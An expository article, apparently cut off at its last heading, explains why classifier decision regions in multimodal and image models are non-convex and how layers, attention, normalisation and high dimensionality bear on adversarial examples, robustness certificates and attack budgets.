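# Why the decision boundaries of multimodal models are non-convex, and what that means for attacks, certificates and robustness measurements

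## What a decision boundary is in a multimodal model

A multimodal model is a machine-learning model that takes in more than one kind of data, such as images and text, or video and sound. Many of these models work as classifiers, which assign each input one answer from a list, such as the object in a photograph or the event in a video clip. All the inputs that receive the same answer form a region in the space of possible inputs, and the surfaces between these regions are the model's decision boundaries. Researchers study the shape of these surfaces largely for security, because an attacker must push an input across a boundary to get a wrong answer. To guarantee an answer, an engineer must show that no boundary passes within some distance of the input.

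### Scores, regions and boundaries

A classifier takes a list of numbers x, computes a score fᵢ(x) for each possible answer i, and returns the answer with the highest score. The decision region of answer i is the set of inputs for which fᵢ(x) is highest. *Classification regions of deep neural networks* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2017) and *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries* (Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues, 2026) define the boundary between answers i and j as the set of points where fᵢ(x) = fⱼ(x). With more than two answers, this set can include points where the model's answer doesn't change. For example, "cat" and "dog" can tie at a point where "truck" scores higher than both. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) excludes such ties by counting a point as part of the boundary only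 if every neighbourhood of it, however small, contains inputs with different answers.

A decision boundary usually has one dimension fewer than the space it divides. The photographs in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset with ten classes, have 32 × 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel. Each photograph is therefore a point in a 3,072-dimensional input space, and the boundaries in that space are 3,071-dimensional surfaces.

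Decision regions also exist in spaces other than the input space. Each layer of a network receives a list of numbers, or vector, and turns it into a new one. An encoder is the part of a model that converts raw data into such an internal vector, and the space of its output vectors is an embedding space, or latent space. At a given layer, the region of "cat" is the set of vectors from which the remaining layers compute "cat".

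### Non-linear, non-convex, disconnected

A region is convex if it contains the entire line segment between any two of its points. In *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023) write the segment between x and y as z(t) = t·x + (1 − t)·y, for t from 0 to 1. For two photographs, the segment is a cross-fade, and at t = 0.5 each pixel is the average of the corresponding pixels in the originals. If the model classifies both photographs as "cat" but not some image in the cross-fade, its "cat" region is not convex.

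A disc with a wide ring around it shows how a region can fail this test. Suppose the answer is A in the disc and B in the ring. *Locally linear attributes of ReLU neural networks* pictures a small network that has learned this task. The disc is convex. The ring is not, because a segment from its left side to its right side runs through the disc, but it is connected, because a path around the disc can join any two of its points without leaving B. If a strip at the top of the ring and another at the bottom are then given a third answer, C, region B becomes disconnected. One piece remains on the left and one on the right, and no path within B joins them.

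Non-linearity, non-convexity and disconnectedness are easy to confuse. A classifier's boundary is non-linear if it is not flat, meaning not a straight line in two dimensions or a plane in three. A region is non-convex if some straight segment between two of its points leaves it, and disconnected if some pair of its points cannot be joined by a path inside it. Every disconnected region is non-convex, and every non-convex region has a non-linear boundary, but neither converse holds. The disc has a curved boundary but is convex, and the ring is non-convex but connected.

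If every score is a linear function of the input, the boundaries are flat and every decision region is convex. Suppose answer i leads every other answer j at both x and y. At any point on the segment between x and y, i's lead over j is a weighted average of its leads at the two ends, so it stays positive and the whole segment lies in i's region. With only two answers, the converse also holds, so if both regions are convex, the boundary between them must be flat. With more answers, the regions can all be convex even though their outlines have corners, as in a honeycomb. The common phrase "non-convex decision boundary" is shorthand, because convexity is a property of regions, and a bent boundary can have a convex region on one side and a non-convex region on the other.

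Curvature measures how fast a boundary bends away from its tangent plane in a given direction. A circle of radius 2 has curvature 1/2, and a straight line has curvature 0. In a high-dimensional space, a boundary has a curvature for each direction along it, so it can be flat in thousands of directions and strongly bent in a few.

A connected region is simply connected if every loop in it can shrink to a point without leaving the region. The ring B is connected but not simply connected, because a loop around the disc cannot shrink to a point without leaving B. Swaminathan and Akgün (2026), in *Empirical Evidence for Simply Connected Decision Regions in Image Classifiers*, examine whether trained image classifiers have regions with such holes. They also warn against inferring the shape of a whole region from its behaviour near one input. A tiny change may move an image across a boundary even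 when the region it leaves is large and connected.

### Small changes and how to measure them

A toy model classifies images of two pixels, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1. Its score for "cat" is 3x₁ + 4x₂, and its score for "dog" is always 2. At the point (0.6, 0.8), "cat" scores 5 and wins. The margin, which is the winning score minus the next highest, is 3.

The gradient of the score difference gives the direction in which the difference rises fastest and the rate at which it rises. Here it is (3, 4) everywhere, with length 5. The shortest straight-line path to the boundary goes in the opposite direction, and subtracting 0.36 from the first pixel and 0.48 from the second produces an exact tie. Two common measures of the size of that change are the ℓ₂ norm, which is its straight-line length (0.6), and the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single number (0.48). The nearest point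 on the boundary depends on which norm is used. An attacker limited only in the ℓ∞ norm would do better to subtract the same amount from both pixels, which reaches the boundary at about 0.43.

A function's Lipschitz constant is the most it can change per unit of distance. For the score difference above it is 5, measured in the ℓ₂ norm. Dividing the margin by this constant gives a distance, 3/5 = 0.6, within which the answer cannot change. In this example, that is exactly the distance to the boundary. When the scores are non-linear, their steepest slope may lie far from the input in question, so the result is only a lower bound on that distance. We can also infer little about the boundary's shape from the constant, since doubling both scores doubles the constant without moving the boundary. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) makes the general point that the Lipschitz constant alone does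 not determine how regular a network's boundary is.

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that the model's answer changes but the correct answer stays the same. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines the second condition by human judgement: people still recognise the altered image as a member of its original class. Without that condition, every photograph close to a real borderline between two classes would count as an attack. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave an early demonstration in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They made an image classifier give a wrong answer by shifting each input number by 0.007, which corresponded to the smallest step an 8-bit image can record.

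The perturbation budget, usually written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), a public ranking of image classifiers, fixes it at 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm or 0.5 in the ℓ₂ norm for CIFAR-10, with pixel values between 0 and 1. It reports robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack within the budget. These two budgets allow quite different changes. Changing all 3,072 numbers in an image by 8/255 gives an ℓ₂ norm of about 1.7, more than three times the ℓ₂ budget. But the ℓ₂ budget would let an attacker change a single number by half its range.

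### Three kinds of multimodal model

*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (Jain, Arık and Thakur, 2026) describes a multimodal model as a chain of three steps. An encoder for each modality turns the raw input into a vector, a fusion step combines the vectors, and an output stage computes the answer. The attacker has a separate budget for each modality, because changes of 0.03 in a pixel and in a sound wave have no common unit. The segment test, and with it the notion of a convex region, applies to text only after an encoder has turned the words into vectors, because there is no sentence half-way between two sentences in the way that there is an array of pixels half-way between two photographs.

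Contrastive image-text models have no fusion step in this sense. The best-known is CLIP, which OpenAI introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). It has separate encoders for images and text, and training on image-caption pairs moves matching pairs together in a shared embedding space and mismatched pairs apart. To classify a photograph, the user writes a list of captions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat", and the model picks the caption whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image vector. The model multiplies the similarities by a learned factor of at most 100 to obtain scores. With that factor at its maximum, similarities of 0.28 for "dog" and 0.25 for "cat" give scores of 28 and 25, a margin of 3. The boundary between the two captions consists of the images that are equally similar to both. The boundaries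 depend on the caption list as well as the model, so adding "a photo of a wolf" may move part of the "dog" region to "wolf" without changing the model's weights.

Fusion classifiers for sound and video have a fixed list of answers, for example events such as a siren or a barking dog. In a common design, the model concatenates the audio and video vectors, and further layers compute one score per event from the combined vector. If a clip can contain several events at once, each event has its own yes-or-no boundary, where its score equals a threshold. Each input is a pair, a soundtrack and a picture sequence, and the boundary runs through the space of all such pairs. Holding the soundtrack fixed and varying the pictures explores a slice of that space. *Can audio-visual integration strengthen robustness under multimodal attacks?* (2021) separates attacks on a single modality, which stay within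 a slice, from audio-visual attacks, which change both. Every slice through a convex region is convex, but a non-convex region can also have convex slices, so an experiment that varies one modality at a time may not reveal the non-convexity.

A vision-language model is a language model with an image encoder. It takes an image x and a text prompt t and writes a reply, y = f(x, t). It is much less obvious here which replies count as the same answer. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (Seferis, Wu and colleagues, 2025) points out that treating every different reply as its own class is useless. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces and replies of 20 pieces, there would be about 10⁹⁴ classes, and changing one comma would cross a boundary. The paper instead uses a judge, usually another language model, to sort the replies into a manageable number of classes. The judge may label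 each reply harmful or harmless, match it to one of a robot's permitted commands, or group replies that mean the same thing.

The boundary then depends on both the model and the judge. A stricter judge moves it, and a judge's mistakes put parts of it in the wrong place. Grouping by meaning is the least settled of these options, because the judge compares each new reply with those already stored, so the classes can depend on which reply came first. Many language models also generate words partly at random, so the same image and prompt can fall on either side of the boundary in different runs. One can still define a boundary for these models, for instance as the set of inputs for which the probability of a harmful reply is one half.

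### The claim that the boundaries are highly non-convex

In *On Adversarial Robustness of Large-scale Audio Visual Learning*, Li, Qu and colleagues (2022) described the decision boundaries of multimodal models as highly non-convex and highly non-linear in the models' latent spaces, and called this the major challenge in analysing them. Whether the description is true of a given model depends first on the layer, and "latent spaces" covers every layer between the raw input and the last layer. Most classifiers compute their final scores as linear functions of the last layer's vector, and Tětková and colleagues prove that the decision regions of such classifiers are therefore always convex at that layer. The same regions may be non-convex or fall into separate pieces when they are traced back through the earlier layers to the raw input.

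Whether a region looks convex also depends on the scale. Fawzi and colleagues found that the boundaries of image classifiers are flat in most directions near a photograph. Over the longer distances between photographs, a random mixture of two images from one region stayed in that region about 80% of the time, and a mixture of five or more usually did not. Their networks handled only images and were small by current standards. The two scales are far apart regardless of the network. Two CIFAR-10 photographs that differ by a quarter of the brightness range in every color value are about 14 apart in the ℓ₂ norm, nearly 28 times the standard attack budget of 0.5. A region can therefore fail the segment test between two photographs even if the boundary is almost flat everywhere an attacker with that budget can reach.

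## How layers turn a flat boundary into a bent one

In most classifiers, the earlier layers turn the input x into a vector h, and a linear last layer turns h into one score per answer. Because the decision regions are convex in the space of h, any non-convexity in the space of x must come from the earlier layers.

### Why the regions are convex at the last layer

A linear last layer gives answer i the score wᵢ·h + bᵢ, where wᵢ is a vector of learned weights and bᵢ is a learned constant. Answer i scores higher than answer j when (wᵢ − wⱼ)·h + (bᵢ − bⱼ) > 0. The vectors h that satisfy this inequality form a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat surface. The model chooses answer i when it scores higher than every other answer, so its region is the intersection of one half-space for each other answer. Half-spaces are convex, and so is any intersection of convex sets, so the region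 is convex. With ten answers, each region has at most nine flat faces. Many classifiers then apply softmax, which turns the scores into probabilities without changing their order, so the regions stay the same. In CLIP, the caption vectors serve as the weights wᵢ.

*The Geometry of Deep Networks* identifies this kind of partition as a power diagram. Each answer has a centre, here wᵢ, and a fixed bonus rᵢ, and a point h belongs to the answer with the smallest ‖h − wᵢ‖² − rᵢ. Setting rᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖² gives exactly the regions of the linear layer.

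The proof covers all vectors h, including those that no input produces. The vectors that inputs produce may form a thin, folded surface in the space of h, and a flat boundary can cut such a surface in several places.

### The smallest fold

Many networks are built from rectified linear units, or ReLUs, which compute relu(z) = max(0, z). A unit is "on" when z is positive and "off" otherwise. Consider a network whose input is a single number x and whose hidden layer has two units, relu(x) and relu(−x). The network classifies x as A if relu(x) + relu(−x) − 1 is positive, and as B if it is negative. The first unit is on only when x is positive and the second only when x is negative, so their sum is |x|. Region A therefore consists of two disconnected pieces, x < −1 and x > 1, with region B between them.

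In the hidden layer's space, with coordinates h₁ and h₂, region A is the half-plane h₁ + h₂ > 1, which is convex. But the inputs map only to an L-shaped curve in that plane, with positive x on the horizontal axis and negative x on the vertical one. The line h₁ + h₂ = 1 crosses this curve twice. The inputs 2 and −2 map to (2, 0) and (0, 2), whose midpoint, (1, 1), is also in A's half-plane, but no input maps to it. The midpoint of the inputs themselves is 0, which maps to (0, 0) and is classified as B.

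### Folding repeatedly

The function T(x) = 2relu(x) − 4relu(x − 0.5) folds the interval from 0 to 1 in half and stretches it back to its full length. It rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as x reaches 1. Its output stays between 0 and 1, so it can be fed into another copy of T. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, stacks copies of T this way, and each added copy doubles the number of peaks in the graph.

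Suppose the answer is A when the final output exceeds 0.5. With one copy of T, the boundary consists of the two points 0.25 and 0.75. With two copies, the output equals 0.5 when the first copy gives 0.25 or 0.75, which happens at 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. Each further copy doubles the number of boundary points, because T takes every value strictly between 0 and 1 at exactly two inputs. After k layers there are 2ᵏ boundary points, so ten layers with 20 units in total give 1,024. Region A then consists of 512 intervals and region B of 513.

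A single hidden layer needs far more units to do this. With m ReLUs, its output along a line has at most m + 1 straight pieces, and each piece can cross the threshold at most once, so 1,024 crossings require at least 1,023 units. *Benefits of depth in neural networks* (Telgarsky, 2016) proves a general version of this contrast. For every k, there is a function that a ReLU network with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units computes exactly, but that no ReLU network with at most k layers and 2ᵏ units can approximate to within an average error of 1/64. The proof counts how often a function crosses the threshold 1/2, because extra layers can multiply that count, while extra units in a layer add to it.

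The theorem holds for inputs of any dimension. If the folding network depends on only one pixel of an image, its boundary in image space is a stack of 1,024 parallel flat sheets. These sheets have no curvature, yet they split each of the two regions into hundreds of pieces. Curvature and non-convexity are therefore separate properties, and measuring one does not determine the other.

### Flat pieces that meet at an angle

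The decision boundary of a ReLU image classifier is made of flat pieces, because the network is linear over any set of inputs that turn on the same units. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call the set of inputs that share one on-off pattern an activation region and prove that each region is convex. The first layer's units cut the input space along flat surfaces, so the inputs that share a pattern in that layer form an intersection of half-spaces. Within each of these cells, the second layer's units are linear functions of the input, so they also make flat cuts, and the same argument applies to each later layer. The cut that a later unit makes can change direction from one cell to the next.

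The decision boundary behaves in the same way. Inside each activation region it is a piece of a flat surface, and it can bend only where it passes into a neighbouring region. A decision region is thus a union of convex cells, and a union of convex cells need not be convex. (Researchers often call these cells linear regions. Strictly, a linear region can combine several activation regions in which the network happens to compute the same linear function, and it need not be convex.)

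*The Geometry of Deep Networks* gives the angle θ at which two neighbouring pieces of the boundary meet. If α and α′ are the gradients of the score difference in the two cells, then cos θ = |α·α′| / (‖α‖ ‖α′‖). For example, the score difference for a two-pixel image could be x₂ − relu(x₁), this time with negative pixel values allowed. Where x₁ is negative, the gradient is (0, 1) and the boundary lies along the horizontal axis. Where x₁ is positive, the gradient is (−1, 1) and the boundary lies along the diagonal x₂ = x₁. The formula gives cos θ = 1/√2, so the boundary turns by 45 degrees. Only the region above the boundary is convex. The region below contains (−2, −0.5) and (2, 1.5) but not their midpoint, (0, 0.5).

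*The Geometry of Deep Networks* finds that the boundary of a two-layer ReLU network with perpendicular first-layer weight vectors bends more where fewer units are on. Each unit that is on adds one term to the gradient. If all the terms have the same length, switching on a second unit turns the boundary by 45 degrees, while switching on a hundredth turns it by less than 6. The paper also reports that no two training images shared a cell in standard networks, at any stage of training. A straight path from one training image to another therefore enters at least one new cell, where the boundary may have a different direction.

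### Curvature that grows with depth

Networks with smooth units have boundaries that curve smoothly instead of bending at corners. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, studied networks with random weights and tanh units, whose S-shaped response levels off at −1 and 1. They placed a linear two-way classifier on the last layer and computed the curvatures of its boundary in the input space. Some of these curvatures grew exponentially with the number of layers.

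Layers can make a boundary more curved by stretching distances. If a layer doubles all distances, a circle of radius 1 in its output corresponds to a circle of radius 1/2 in its input, so tracing a boundary back through that layer doubles its curvature. Stretching alone would leave a flat boundary flat, but the non-linear units in the later layers bend it a little, and the earlier layers then magnify the bend. Poole and colleagues measure the stretching with a factor χ₁, the average amount by which one layer multiplies the squared length of a small change. As nearby inputs pass through the network, they move together if χ₁ is below 1, which the paper calls the ordered phase, and apart if it is above 1, the chaotic phase.

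The exponential growth occurs only in the chaotic phase, which requires large enough weights. The theory also assumes very wide layers, and the simulations used 1,000 units per layer. Poole and colleagues derived formulas for curves passing forward through the network, but they showed the growth of the boundary's curvature only numerically. These results all describe networks before training, so the curvature of a trained network's boundary has to be measured.

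ReLU networks with standard starting weights sit exactly between the two phases. The standard method, He initialisation, draws each weight at random with a variance of 2 divided by the number of inputs to the unit. A ReLU has slope 1 for half of its inputs and slope 0 for the other half, so χ₁ = 2 × ½ = 1. Hanin, Jeong and Rolnick (2021), in *Deep ReLU Networks Preserve Expected Length*, proved that the average length of a curve does not grow with depth in such networks, and even shrinks slightly. They traced the belief that length grows partly to a factor of 2 missing from an earlier paper's theorem. But multiplying all weights and biases by 1.1 would make the curve about 117 times longer after 50 layers. Length does not measure boundary curvature, but exponential stretching magnifies bends in the tanh networks, and ReLU networks with standard starting weights lack that stretching on average.

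### Far fewer pieces than the maximum

The folding network's weights are carefully chosen, and ordinary networks have far fewer linear regions. Along a line segment, a network with n ReLUs can have at most 2ⁿ regions. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks*, proved that at random initialisation the average number is only proportional to n and to the segment's length. Each unit switches on or off where its input crosses a threshold. If that input changes at a moderate rate along the segment, it crosses a randomly placed threshold only a few times, so each unit adds a few regions instead of doubling the total.

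They then trained fully connected networks on MNIST, a dataset of 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, to test accuracies of 95–98%. At the start of training, the number of regions along lines through the origin and a training image was close to the number of units. It fell slightly early in training, rose again, and stayed within a small factor of its starting value. They also added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the weights and biases of a folding network, which removed most of its linear pieces.

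That fragility arises because many teeth require either steep slopes or very exact thresholds. T has a slope of 2, so ten stacked copies have a slope of 1,024. A gentler fold, y − 2relu(y − c), with c starting at 1/2 and halving at each layer, keeps the slope at 1 and still produces 1,024 boundary points. But its final output varies by less than 0.001, so an error of 0.0005 in the final threshold would erase them all. *Deep Neural Variation Spaces* (2026) shows that if T is multiplied by any factor up to 1/2, stacking any number of copies produces only one tooth. The paper concludes that depth has little or no advantage for such sawtooth functions if a network's size is measured by a norm, which grows with each rescaling by a factor above 1, instead of by its number of units.

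Training might still produce many regions if a task required them, so Hanin and Rolnick trained networks with three layers of 32 units to memorise random labels for random points in a plane. Their theory predicts about 96²/2 = 4,608 regions at the start of training. The number rose with the amount of memorisation, but only by a small constant factor, and on the hardest version the network failed to learn at all. Hanin and Rolnick also prove that the average number of regions per unit of volume has an upper bound that does not depend on depth. The proof assumes random weights and biases, gradients of limited size and no shared weights. It therefore does not cover convolutional networks, which reuse the same weights across an image, though they expect a similar result there. They also note that the gradients may not stay limited during training, so the evidence for trained networks is experimental.

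The regions are "few" only relative to an enormous maximum. The bound grows as the number of units raised to the power of the input dimension. For a network with n units and more than n inputs, it is 2ⁿ, the number of possible on-off patterns. The bound is therefore of little use for the full input space of a small image classifier, and the informative results are those for lines and planes. Even on a line, n regions allow up to about n boundary crossings between two answers, which is a loose limit for a network with millions of units. A decision region can also be non-convex with very few linear pieces, as in the two-unit network. The experiments make folding as extreme as the sawtooth's unlikely in trained networks, but they don't rule out ordinary non-convexity.

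The size of the linear regions also doesn't determine how far an attacker must move an input, because a decision boundary can run through the middle of a region. In a purely linear classifier, the whole input space is one linear region, and the boundary may still be close to every photograph. Hanin and Rolnick nonetheless suggest the distance from an input to the edge of its linear region as a rough lower bound on the distance to an adversarial example, reasoning that two inputs in the same region probably get the same answer. In the MNIST experiments, the average distance to the edge was between 0.4/n and 1.5/n.

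### Attention and normalisation

Many current encoders for images, text and sound are transformers, which have two components that are not piecewise linear. The first is attention, which lets each token (a part of the input, such as a word piece or an image patch) use information from the others. The layer computes a query vector, a key vector and a value vector for each token. For a token with query q, it outputs a weighted average of the value vectors vⱼ of all tokens j, with weights proportional to exp(q·kⱼ/√d), where kⱼ is the key of token j and d is the number of entries in q. These weights vary smoothly with the input, so the layer has no linear regions, and its boundaries are generally curved surfaces without corners.

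Attention bends the boundary partly through the exponential and partly by multiplying functions of the input together. Queries and keys are both linear in the input, so their product is quadratic, and multiplying by the values makes it cubic. Lai, Lim and Liu (2024), in *Attention is a smoothed cubic spline*, replace the exponential weights with ReLUs and prove that the layer then consists of cubic pieces. Stacking t such layers raises the degree to at most 3ᵗ, which is 531,441 for 12 layers, though a trained network's boundary may be much simpler. Even a product of two inputs can split a region, since x₁x₂ > 1 holds in two separate areas, one where both inputs are positive and one where both are negative.

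Attention has linear regions in the extreme case where each query attends only to its highest-scoring key, which Su and Liu (2026) study in *Geometric Capacity of Transformers*. With the keys held fixed, the queries that select a given key form a convex cell, and the cells make up a power diagram, as the answers do at a linear last layer. When one token varies and the context stays fixed, the maximum number of linear regions in a transformer without normalisation grows as the number of tokens raised to the power of heads times layers. Heads are attention units that work in parallel, and the result holds as long as there are fewer heads than dimensions. With 12 heads and 12 layers, the exponent is 144. Like the 2ⁿ regions of ReLU networks, this is a maximum over all possible weights, not an estimate of how many regions a trained model has.

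Real attention comes close to this extreme case only where one key scores well above the rest. With 100 tokens, if the best key's scaled score is 10 higher than every other, Su and Liu's bound implies that the output differs from the hard choice by at most 0.5% of the largest distance between the winning value vector and any other. With a lead of 1, the bound is too loose to be useful. When the keys also change with the input, as in a full self-attention layer, the conditions for selecting a key become quadratic, so even the hard-choice cells can have curved sides.

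The second component is normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size. RMSNorm divides the vector by the root mean square of its entries, while LayerNorm subtracts the mean of the entries and then divides by their standard deviation. Because both divisors depend on the input, Su and Liu leave these layers out of their counts, and Lai and colleagues leave them out of their spline description.

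RMSNorm, for example, rescales a two-number input (x₁, x₂) to length √2 without changing its direction. If the next layer outputs A when the first normalised number exceeds 1, and B otherwise, region A is the wedge of inputs within 45 degrees of the positive x₁ axis. This wedge is convex, but region B, which covers the remaining 270 degrees, is not. With more than two inputs, the same rule gives a cone with a curved surface. If the threshold were 0, the boundary would stay flat, because dividing by a positive number does not change a sign. The bend therefore comes from combining the normalisation with a non-zero threshold. Some networks instead normalise with fixed averages stored during training. That step is linear after training, so it adds no bends.

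## Why other classes lie close in high dimensions

The distance between a photograph and a decision boundary depends partly on the number of dimensions, whether the boundary is flat or curved. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most points of a large region lie near its edge, whatever the region's shape. Mathematicians call this concentration of measure, and since 2018 several groups have used it to prove that adversarial examples must exist. Their proofs rest on assumptions that photographs do not satisfy, so other researchers have tried to measure how close the classes are to each other in trained networks.

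### Most of a large region lies near its edge

If you cut a layer of thickness 0.01 off every face of a cube with sides of length 1, the remaining cube has 94% of the original volume in three dimensions. In the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 photograph, the fraction is 0.98³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻²⁷. Almost every point in the original 3,072-dimensional cube therefore has at least one coordinate within 0.01 of 0 or 1.

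The same effect appears at the boundary between two classes. Bastounis, Higham and Tyukin, in *A Survey of Inevitability Results in AI Instability*, consider points spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, with class A in the northern hemisphere and class B in the southern. The squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1, and no coordinate is special, so each square averages 1/n. A typical point is therefore only about 1/√n above or below the equator. For n = 3,072 that is 0.018, although the poles are 2 apart. A small, well-aimed change carries nearly any point into the other hemisphere, even though the classifier is perfect and its boundary is flat. (A random change of the same length rarely does, because it runs almost entirely along the boundary.)

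By the isoperimetric inequality for the sphere, a hemisphere has the fewest points within a given distance of it among all regions that cover half the surface. A curved boundary that divides the sphere into equal halves therefore has at least as many points nearby as a flat one. In 3,072 dimensions, fewer than one point in three million lies more than 0.1 from either kind of boundary.

### A theorem for every shape of boundary

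Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, prove a similar result for the cube of all images with pixel values between 0 and 1. The classifier can be of any kind, but the decision region of the class in question must fill at most half of the cube. This holds for every class except possibly one. The images of the class must also follow a probability density that never exceeds some finite value U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1, and crowding the images together raises U. A random image from the class is then either misclassified or within ℓ₂ distance ε of an input that gets a different answer, with probability at least

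1 − U·e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

The exponent here follows Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, who corrected a misprint in the original statement.

Everything outside the class's region fills at least half of the cube. By an isoperimetric inequality for the cube, the points farther than ε from this outside part have a total volume of at most e^(−πε²)/(2πε). Only these points are safe, and the class can place at most U times that volume of its probability on them. The argument doesn't depend on the region's shape, so the same limit applies to convex and non-convex regions.

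With U = 1, the formula implies that at least 85% of images are vulnerable or misclassified at the standard CIFAR-10 budget of ε = 0.5, and at least 99% at ε = 1. By comparison, two random points in the 3,072-dimensional cube are about 22.6 apart. The guarantee is much weaker in the ℓ∞ norm. If a classifier's output depends only on whether one pixel value exceeds 0.5, an attacker with the standard ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 can change it for only about 6% of evenly spread points.

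Shafahi and colleagues also define adversarial examples more broadly than is usual for photographs. The model's answer must differ from the original image's class, but the correct answer may change too, as it does when a point on the sphere crosses the equator.

*Adversarial Spheres* (2018) presents a related theorem for two classes that lie on concentric spheres in n dimensions. If a model misclassifies even a small, fixed share of a sphere, most of the correctly classified points on it are within a distance of order 1/√n of an error. The theorem does not apply to a model without errors, such as one that compares an input's distance from the centre with a threshold half-way between the two radii. The boundary of that model is a sphere equally far from both classes, and the region outside it is non-convex. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a method that learns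 a near-perfect robust classifier for this task from a modest amount of data, whereas standard networks become extremely difficult to train robustly on it as the dimension grows. Their vulnerability therefore comes from what they learned rather than from the non-convexity of the region.

### Convolutional networks with random weights

Other proofs hold for any data distribution but assume that the network's weights are random, as they are before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) applies concentration of measure to rotations. When the first layer's weights are random, rotating the input is statistically the same as drawing a new network. If the units' response is odd (σ(−z) = −σ(z)), half of all rotations give a positive score and half a negative one. In many dimensions, almost every rotation is close to both halves, so a slight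 rotation of the input can flip the answer. The proof covers networks of any depth with odd units, and ReLU networks of constant depth, but it doesn't show how to find the rotation.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, prove that a single gradient step can find such a change. They show that three things hold with high probability:

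- The score at the input is at most some constant a in absolute value.
- The gradient at the input has at least some length C.
- Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3.

If the score is positive, following the gradient downhill for a distance of 2a/C lowers it by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3, which is more than a, so the score becomes negative. The gradient hardly changes along the way, so the attack doesn't depend on any bend in the boundary. For an input x of N numbers, most of them not close to zero, the change has length of order ‖x‖/√N. With 3,072 numbers, that is about 2% of the input's length, times a constant that the theorem doesn't specify.

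The proof requires constant depth, smooth units (which excludes ReLUs) and layers whose widths do not grow much. It also requires the number of channels at each position to grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of positions, and Daniely's result for ReLUs has a similar condition. Colour photographs have three channels at any resolution, so they fail this condition as resolution grows. More importantly, both theorems concern networks with random weights, which have not learned any classes, and neither covers how training affects these distances.

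### Photographs are too concentrated for the theorems

People still recognise a photograph after the changes that fool a network. Answering as people would is itself a classifier, and it is robust at perturbation budgets where trained networks fail. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) write in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* that networks are still nowhere near as robust as human vision after a decade of work. If a theorem makes adversarial examples unavoidable for all classifiers at these budgets, photographs must violate one of its assumptions.

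The theorem for the cube probably gives weak guarantees for real images because of its limit on density, U. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in an exponentially small part of the space. To test whether image classes are this concentrated, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues enclosed the images of each class in a box aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and computed λ = −ln(volume)/n. For vegetable seeds photographed at 32 × 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80, which corresponds to a volume of about 10⁻¹⁰⁶⁷. The density of a class inside such a box must reach at least 10¹⁰⁶⁷ somewhere. With U that large, the formula gives no guarantee until ε reaches about 28, which is more than the typical distance between two random points in the cube.

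At 96 × 96 pixels, λ averaged 2.91, so the classes became more concentrated as the resolution rose. These values are rough, because the calculation needed at least 30,000 images per class, and the researchers produced most of them by flipping, rotating, cropping and filtering a few hundred originals. But even if λ were a hundred times smaller, the formula would still give no guarantee at the size of successful attacks. Concentration doesn't prove that a robust classifier exists, since the classes must also be far enough apart, which is generally intractable to check for real images.

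The variety of the images may matter more than the number of pixels. Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the handwritten digits of MNIST by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels. With 2 × 2 blocks, the number of dimensions quadruples, and the ℓ₂ length of both the image and the change needed to fool the best possible classifier doubles, so the best achievable robustness stays the same relative to the size of the image. In their experiments, digits enlarged to 3,136 dimensions were far harder to attack than CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072, with or without adversarial training (training on attacked images). They attribute at least part of the difference to the more varied content of CIFAR-10. They call the question of whether adversarial examples are inevitable ill-posed, because the answer depends on the data, the attacker's strength and the norm.

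Resolution still affected trained networks. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues trained 192 networks on three image sets at four resolutions, from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels. For the most robust network at each resolution, they measured the mean squared change per pixel value that was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. From the lowest to the highest resolution, this figure fell by a factor of about 6 for food photographs and more than 20 for AI-generated images. The total ℓ₂ length of the change rose, for food photographs from about 2.0 to 5.2, because the larger images have 39 times as many pixel values. But with enlarged digits and a classifier at the theoretical limit, the length would have risen 6.25-fold. The networks therefore became more fragile relative to image size, which the density argument cannot explain. The paper does not establish whether the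 cause is high-dimensional geometry, the data or the networks.

An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer has to go somewhat farther than one who will accept any wrong answer. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues prove that if every answer's region fills at least a fraction V of the cube, reaching a chosen region adds at most about √(ln(1/V)/π) to the distance in the untargeted theorem. For V = 1/10 this is 0.86, in any number of dimensions. The proof again assumes a bounded density, but the experiments are consistent with its result. In the most robust networks, the changes needed to reach a chosen class were on average 1.5 to 2 times as long as those needed to reach any wrong class.

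### Perceptual manifolds

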